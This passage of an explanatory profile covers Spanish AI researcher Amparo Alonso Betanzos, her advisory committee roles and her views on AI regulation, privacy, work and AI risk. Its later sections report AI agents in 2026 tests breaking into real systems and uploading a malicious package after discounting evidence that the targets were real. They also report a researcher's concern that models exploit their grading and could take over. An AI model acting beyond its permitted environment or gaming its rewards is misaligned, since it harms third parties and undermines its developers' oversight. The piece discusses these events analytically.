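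She was not an outside critic of the strategy, since she was on CAIA when the government adopted it. Five months after the event, she and two of the other speakers, Barro and Ulises Cortés of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, joined a new government committee.

### The committee of AESIA's Ideas Lab

That committee is the Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA, or Advisory Committee of the AI Ideas Lab. The lab is a think tank inside AESIA that Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, presented in A Coruña on 9 April 2026. Barro chairs the committee. La Moncloa's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA* (2026) lists 27 members, though La Moncloa published biographies of only 24. The philosopher Daniel Innerarity is one of the three without a biography.

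Nine of the committee's members are academics, including Alonso Betanzos and Bolón Canedo. The others come from public bodies, business associations, and trade unions and other civil society groups. According to La Moncloa's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio* (2026), the committee's tasks are to advise on the lab's plans, improve the lab's work, and propose experts for working groups on particular subjects. The full committee has to meet only once a year, and its reports are not binding.

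Barro has called the lab "the intelligence of artificial intelligence itself", according to CiTIUS, the research centre he directs. The lab's formal independence is limited. Committee members may write short analyses on any subject, but the lab's management gives final approval. María González Veracruz, who heads that management, is both president of AESIA and the secretary of state responsible for AI policy. A committee member who wanted to publish a sharp criticism of the government would therefore need approval from a body led by a member of the government.

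The committee's legal basis is unclear. Neither La Moncloa's description nor the ministry's announcement, *La AESIA crea su Laboratorio de Ideas* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026), cites a law or decree. La Moncloa's description mentions only that members serve for one year from the resolution that appoints them. AESIA most likely set up the committee under its general power to organise its own work.

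The announcement doesn't mention CAIA, so there is no good reason to call the new committee its successor. CAIA advised the ministry on AI policy in general, while the committee advises a think tank within one agency. CAIA may still exist, since the April biographies list Asunción Gómez Pérez, a professor in Madrid, as a current member, though that entry may be out of date. A third body, the International Advisory Council on AI, is easy to confuse with both. The government set it up in 2024 with its own rules, and one of its tasks is to advise on lines of thought that AESIA will develop later, according to the BOE (2024).

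Alonso Betanzos, Gómez Pérez and Herrera have all served on CAIA, contributed to HispanIA 2040 and joined the new committee. The government evidently values their advice, but it also draws on a fairly small circle, so a long list of appointments is weaker evidence of any one member's influence than it might seem.

The lab chose four subjects for its first year: women, disinformation, children and work. Groups on women and disinformation started in April. At a meeting in Madrid on 30 June, the committee reviewed their progress and approved the other two, according to *El Laboratorio de Ideas de la AESIA abre nuevas líneas de trabajo* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026). The lab had also held meetings in several cities, where schoolchildren, older people, women's associations and business groups could raise their concerns and learn the basics of AI. The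 group on women met again shortly before 15 July, according to the University of Deusto's *Deusto takes part in the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial* (2026).

All this is preparatory work. The ministry's June statement mentions proposals from the experts, but no finished report or resulting policy. Neither of the ministry's two statements names Alonso Betanzos, so only her seat among the academics is documented. If her one-year term began at the launch, it runs until April 2027.

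## What does she say about the ethics, regulation and dangers of AI?

Alonso Betanzos thinks society, not technology companies alone, should decide what kind of AI it wants. She has said so mostly in short interviews and speeches, which make her general position clear but don't set out the exact rules she would like. She has also played down the idea that AI is out of control, which was already hard to defend when she said it.

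### Rules for companies

Before opening a philosophy conference in Vigo on 19 October 2026, she told the newspaper *Atlántico* that AI is a revolution in habits, business and daily life (Baena, *La IA no solo afecta a la tecnología, sino también a la vida cotidiana*, 2026). She said ethical rules should therefore govern companies' research and ensure unbiased development and "democratic access". She saw a danger in Americans who favour self-regulation, and added that they even want to rename AI "superintelligence".

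President Trump had already ordered federal agencies on 29 September to call AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump the same day, so her worry about self-regulation had some basis.

The "ethics" she wants to regulate companies could mean laws or codes of conduct. Her distrust of self-regulation suggests laws, but she didn't tell *Atlántico* what they should require or who should enforce them.

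"Unbiased" is also harder to turn into a rule than it sounds. Suppose a bank uses a program to predict which borrowers will default. In one district, 50 of 100 applicants would default, and in another, 20 of 100 would. In both districts the program catches 80% of the defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags would default. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 reliable borrowers (20%) in the first district and only 4 of 80 (5%) in the second. As long as the default rates differ and the program makes mistakes, it can't treat the districts equally on all three measures, so a regulator has to choose which one matters most.

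Her views on AI ethics and regulation take business into account. At an event for Galician entrepreneurs in November 2024, she called for ethics to be part of AI development and for universities and companies to work more closely together, according to CITIC's *Amparo Alonso analyzes the future of artificial intelligence at MEET_IA* (2024). In *La Inteligencia Artificial y la prospectiva* ("Artificial intelligence and foresight"), an essay she wrote in late 2021, she supported European regulation partly because it could create a single digital market. She also complained in the essay that bureaucracy was hindering companies and might drive them elsewhere.

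### The 2023 pause and the AI Act

Alonso Betanzos is not known to have commented publicly on the best-known proposal to restrain AI, a March 2023 open letter in which researchers and business leaders asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

Spanish researchers disagreed about the letter. Terrasa (2023), in *Cómo regular el auge de la IA*, quotes Ulises Cortés, who signed it and later spoke alongside Alonso Betanzos at the Santiago seminar. Óscar Cordón, a professor of AI in Granada, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. José Ignacio Latorre, who has written a book on ethics for machines, shared some of the signatories' concerns but wanted lawmakers to speed up rather than scientists to slow down. ELLIS Alicante's *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also argues for intelligent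 regulation and against "sensationalistic apocalypticism". Alonso Betanzos's later statements are closest to Latorre's position, but they don't establish what she thought of the letter at the time.

Her opinion of the AI Act's adoption is also hard to find. She described Europe as favouring regulation in her academy lecture, a week before the European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, but that doesn't show whether she thinks legislators struck the right balance.

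### China, the United States and Europe

Her distrust of companies is part of a wider argument about power. She has compared China, the United States and Europe at least four times: in her interview with Villalba for Mapfre while she was AEPIA president, in the 2021 essay, in the academy lecture that CITIC reported, and in Baena's article.

| Occasion | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
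| Mapfre, 2021 or earlier | First; the government decides on privacy and facial recognition | Second; companies invest much more than the state | Third; a more ethical approach, with talent but few very large companies |
| Essay, late 2021 | Biggest investor; wants to lead the world by 2030 | Its companies lead, including "technological monopolies" | A "third way" of transparent, auditable AI that serves people |
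| Academy, March 2024 | First in investment | Second, but home to the main companies | Third; wants AI to serve citizens and favours regulation |
| *Atlántico*, October 2026 | Under government control | Large companies in Trump's circle | Small companies, with a concern for ethical regulation |

Europe's part in this comparison has hardly changed. But in the first three versions she mostly described a race and ranked the three regions in it, while in 2026 she distinguished them by who controls the technology. Her criticism of the American companies also became more political. In 2021 she objected to their hold on digital information and online trade, and in 2026 she pointed to their closeness to the president.

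The ranking was doubtful anyway. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2024, private investors put about $67 billion into American AI in 2023 and about $8 billion into Chinese AI. Including Chinese government spending, which is harder to measure, would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

She seems to recognise that Europe can write excellent rules and still depend on American or Chinese systems. She warned Villalba that a country that doesn't do its own research has to buy it, and then "others are going to decide for you". In the essay she recommended coordinated European investment, more venture capital, and long-term plans that survive a change of government. She also wrote that Spain's and Galicia's AI strategies had come later than those of France and Germany and with less money. She was on the Spanish government's advisory council at the time, and this is a rare public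 example of her criticising government policy.

### Privacy

Alonso Betanzos told *Atlántico* that European law aims to protect citizens' privacy when others handle their data, but that some heads of American companies, whom she didn't name, have said they see things differently. Baena describes her as a firm defender of big data, so she presumably wants data collection regulated rather than stopped.

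She said that young people feel differently about exposing their lives on social media, and that control over personal data also depends on how responsible each person is.

That is partly true, but people often can't tell what a program will infer from their data. For example, few of the Reddit users in her laboratory's toxicity study could have expected researchers to predict their behaviour from their comments. Being careful also doesn't help people much when friends post photographs of them.

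Some of her other proposals would make developers protect people, which they are in a better position to do. In the abstract of her academy lecture, published by the Real Academia de Ciencias Exactas, Físicas y Naturales, she recommends "privacy by design", which means building privacy protection into a system from the start. In the 2021 essay, she suggests that small companies form networks to share what their systems have learned without sharing the data.

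### Work and education

The essay also contains her starkest warning about jobs. She reported an estimate that automation would eliminate 4 to 5 million jobs in Spain, where about 20 million people were then employed, and asked governments to deal with this urgently. She also expected new occupations and more jobs in which people work closely with machines.

Her forecast of how fast companies would adopt AI was far too high. She wrote that under 30% of Spanish companies used it and that the share might reach 80% around 2025. *HispanIA 2040* later put it at about 8% for small and medium-sized companies. Surveys define AI use differently, but not enough to explain the gap. Slow adoption may be one reason Spain had more people in work in 2025 than in 2021.

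Her main remedy is education. She wants schools to teach computational thinking from the earliest years, partly to attract girls, since women made up less than 13% of computer engineering students. She told Villalba that the figure was around 30% when she started as a professor. She also proposed that universities run short courses that companies could send their staff to.

She also sees scientific knowledge as protection against manipulation. On joining the academy in 2023, she told CITIC that not knowing about science and technology "makes us less free and more manageable". She thinks politicians make better-informed decisions when they listen to scientists.

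### The alarm of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the danger of AI became front-page news in Spain. AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision, had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. In *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades*, Villarreal (2026) mentions an OpenAI incident that affected Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic, another AI company, had disclosed four incidents of its own by 9 September.

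Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called for a slowdown that month, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). On 11 September, Vázquez Paredes (2026) reported in *Alarma global por el avance sin freno de la IA* that technology leaders were warning that superintelligence could escape human control.

Five days later the news site El Español featured Alonso Betanzos in an article headlined *¿Es realmente peligrosa la inteligencia artificial?* ("Is artificial intelligence really dangerous?", 2026). The headline is followed by the quotation "It's not the first time the alarms have gone off", which is presumably hers, since she is the expert the article introduces. She said that we must decide what type of AI we want "as soon as possible" and that "we can't let the technology companies handle this".

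Earlier alarms that came to nothing are a reason to examine a new one closely, but they are weak evidence that it is false. The 2026 alarm followed real break-ins, whereas the 2023 letter was mostly about what future systems might do. Her demand for a quick decision suggests that she didn't think Spain could ignore the matter.

Other Spanish experts were calm too. The head of AESIA denied that AI was out of control but asked for more transparency and responsibility (Europa Press, *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"*, 2026). A day earlier, the agency had quoted experts who wanted "neither alarmism nor indifference" (*Expertos ante una posible pérdida de control de la IA*, 2026).

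### Is uncontrolled AI only a Hollywood story?

In October, Alonso Betanzos told *Atlántico* that people need to separate the technology from Hollywood science fiction, which can give the impression that AI is somewhat uncontrolled, "and that is not so".

In her earlier interview with Villalba, she had blamed films, among other things, for making girls think that computing is for boys, and she had rejected their picture of the computer scientist as a loner. She is surely right that many people's idea of dangerous AI comes from films, but by October 2026 there was much better evidence about the dangers, some of it from a company that builds these systems.

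In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined its four cases. It had given its Claude models hacking exercises and told them they were in a simulation. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning the models didn't act as their developers intended. They had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

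Her remark was wrong as a description of AI in October 2026, although part of what happened fits it. People set the hacking tasks and made the configuration error, and nobody found a machine plotting against its makers. But "uncontrolled" is a fair word for a program that breaks into a stranger's computer while its developers think it is confined to a test. The configuration error doesn't explain everything, either, because the models had evidence that the targets were real and carried on.

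In 2021 she wrote, less reassuringly, that a program for the board game Go played even better once it stopped learning from human games, and that experts still couldn't work out how it played. She also expected machines to supply better information and people to keep making the final decision. AI agents weaken that arrangement. Alicia Ortiz de Zárate, a researcher at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, explains in EFE's *La inteligencia artificial "se nos va de las manos"* (2026) that they have more autonomy and less human supervision than earlier generative AI.

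Alonso Betanzos was more careful in her prize speech, which Código Cero reported on 5 November, and treated control of AI as something people still have to secure. She asked for AI that is powerful and innovative, "but not at any price", and that is also responsible by design and explainable "when we need it". Above all, she wanted technology that people can "understand, adapt and control". She hoped AI's future would depend on what people decide it should do, not only on what it can do.

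### Who answers for a tool?

In her academy lecture of March 2024, she called AI simply a tool and stressed society's responsibility for using it properly, according to CITIC. "Tool" is an odd word for an agent that chooses its own steps, so her remark makes more sense as a claim that people and companies remain answerable for what their AI does. She hasn't publicly applied this to the break-ins, so the argument that follows is only one she could make.

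A company that tests a hacking program on a badly configured network has made a mistake, and it shouldn't escape the consequences by saying that the model acted by itself. The law can hold the company liable without treating AI as a passive object. Under article 1905 of Spain's Civil Code, whoever keeps an animal generally has to pay for the harm it does, even if it escapes, and even though an animal has a will of its own. So Alonso Betanzos could accept that AI sometimes acts outside its developers' control and still hold them responsible, which is the more important half of her view.

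Some Spanish researchers have made the demand explicitly. In Agencia SINC's report of a press meeting in September, three experts call talk of extinction a smokescreen for real and immediate problems. They want the authorities to call the models' hacks "cybercrimes" and hold the developers directly liable. The speakers included Ramón López de Mántaras of the Spanish National Research Council. Alonso Betanzos also focuses on companies, but in her reported remarks she doesn't accuse anyone of using talk of extinction as a distraction.

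*Inteligencia artificial en el debate público*, a study of Spanish digital media in the year after ChatGPT's launch, gives some support to that accusation. It suggests that some company representatives may emphasise long-term dangers out of self-interest, drawing attention away from present ones and making regulation harder. It adds that presenting AI as an uncontrollable force makes human responsibility for it less visible. The study also found people who minimise the risks and try to discredit those who warn of them.

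The accusation fits Amodei's 2026 position less well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for such laws, though critics suspect they would favour the largest companies.

Many people who fear losing control of AI also don't work for companies that could profit from that fear. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

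If Christiano is even roughly right, holding companies answerable for harm isn't enough. Liability makes companies careful because they expect to pay for harm afterwards, and after an AI takeover there might be no court able to make them pay. Checks would have to come before a company trains or releases a dangerous model. The rules Alonso Betanzos wants for companies' research could include such checks, but in her reported remarks she has not said whether they should, or how likely she thinks a loss of control is.
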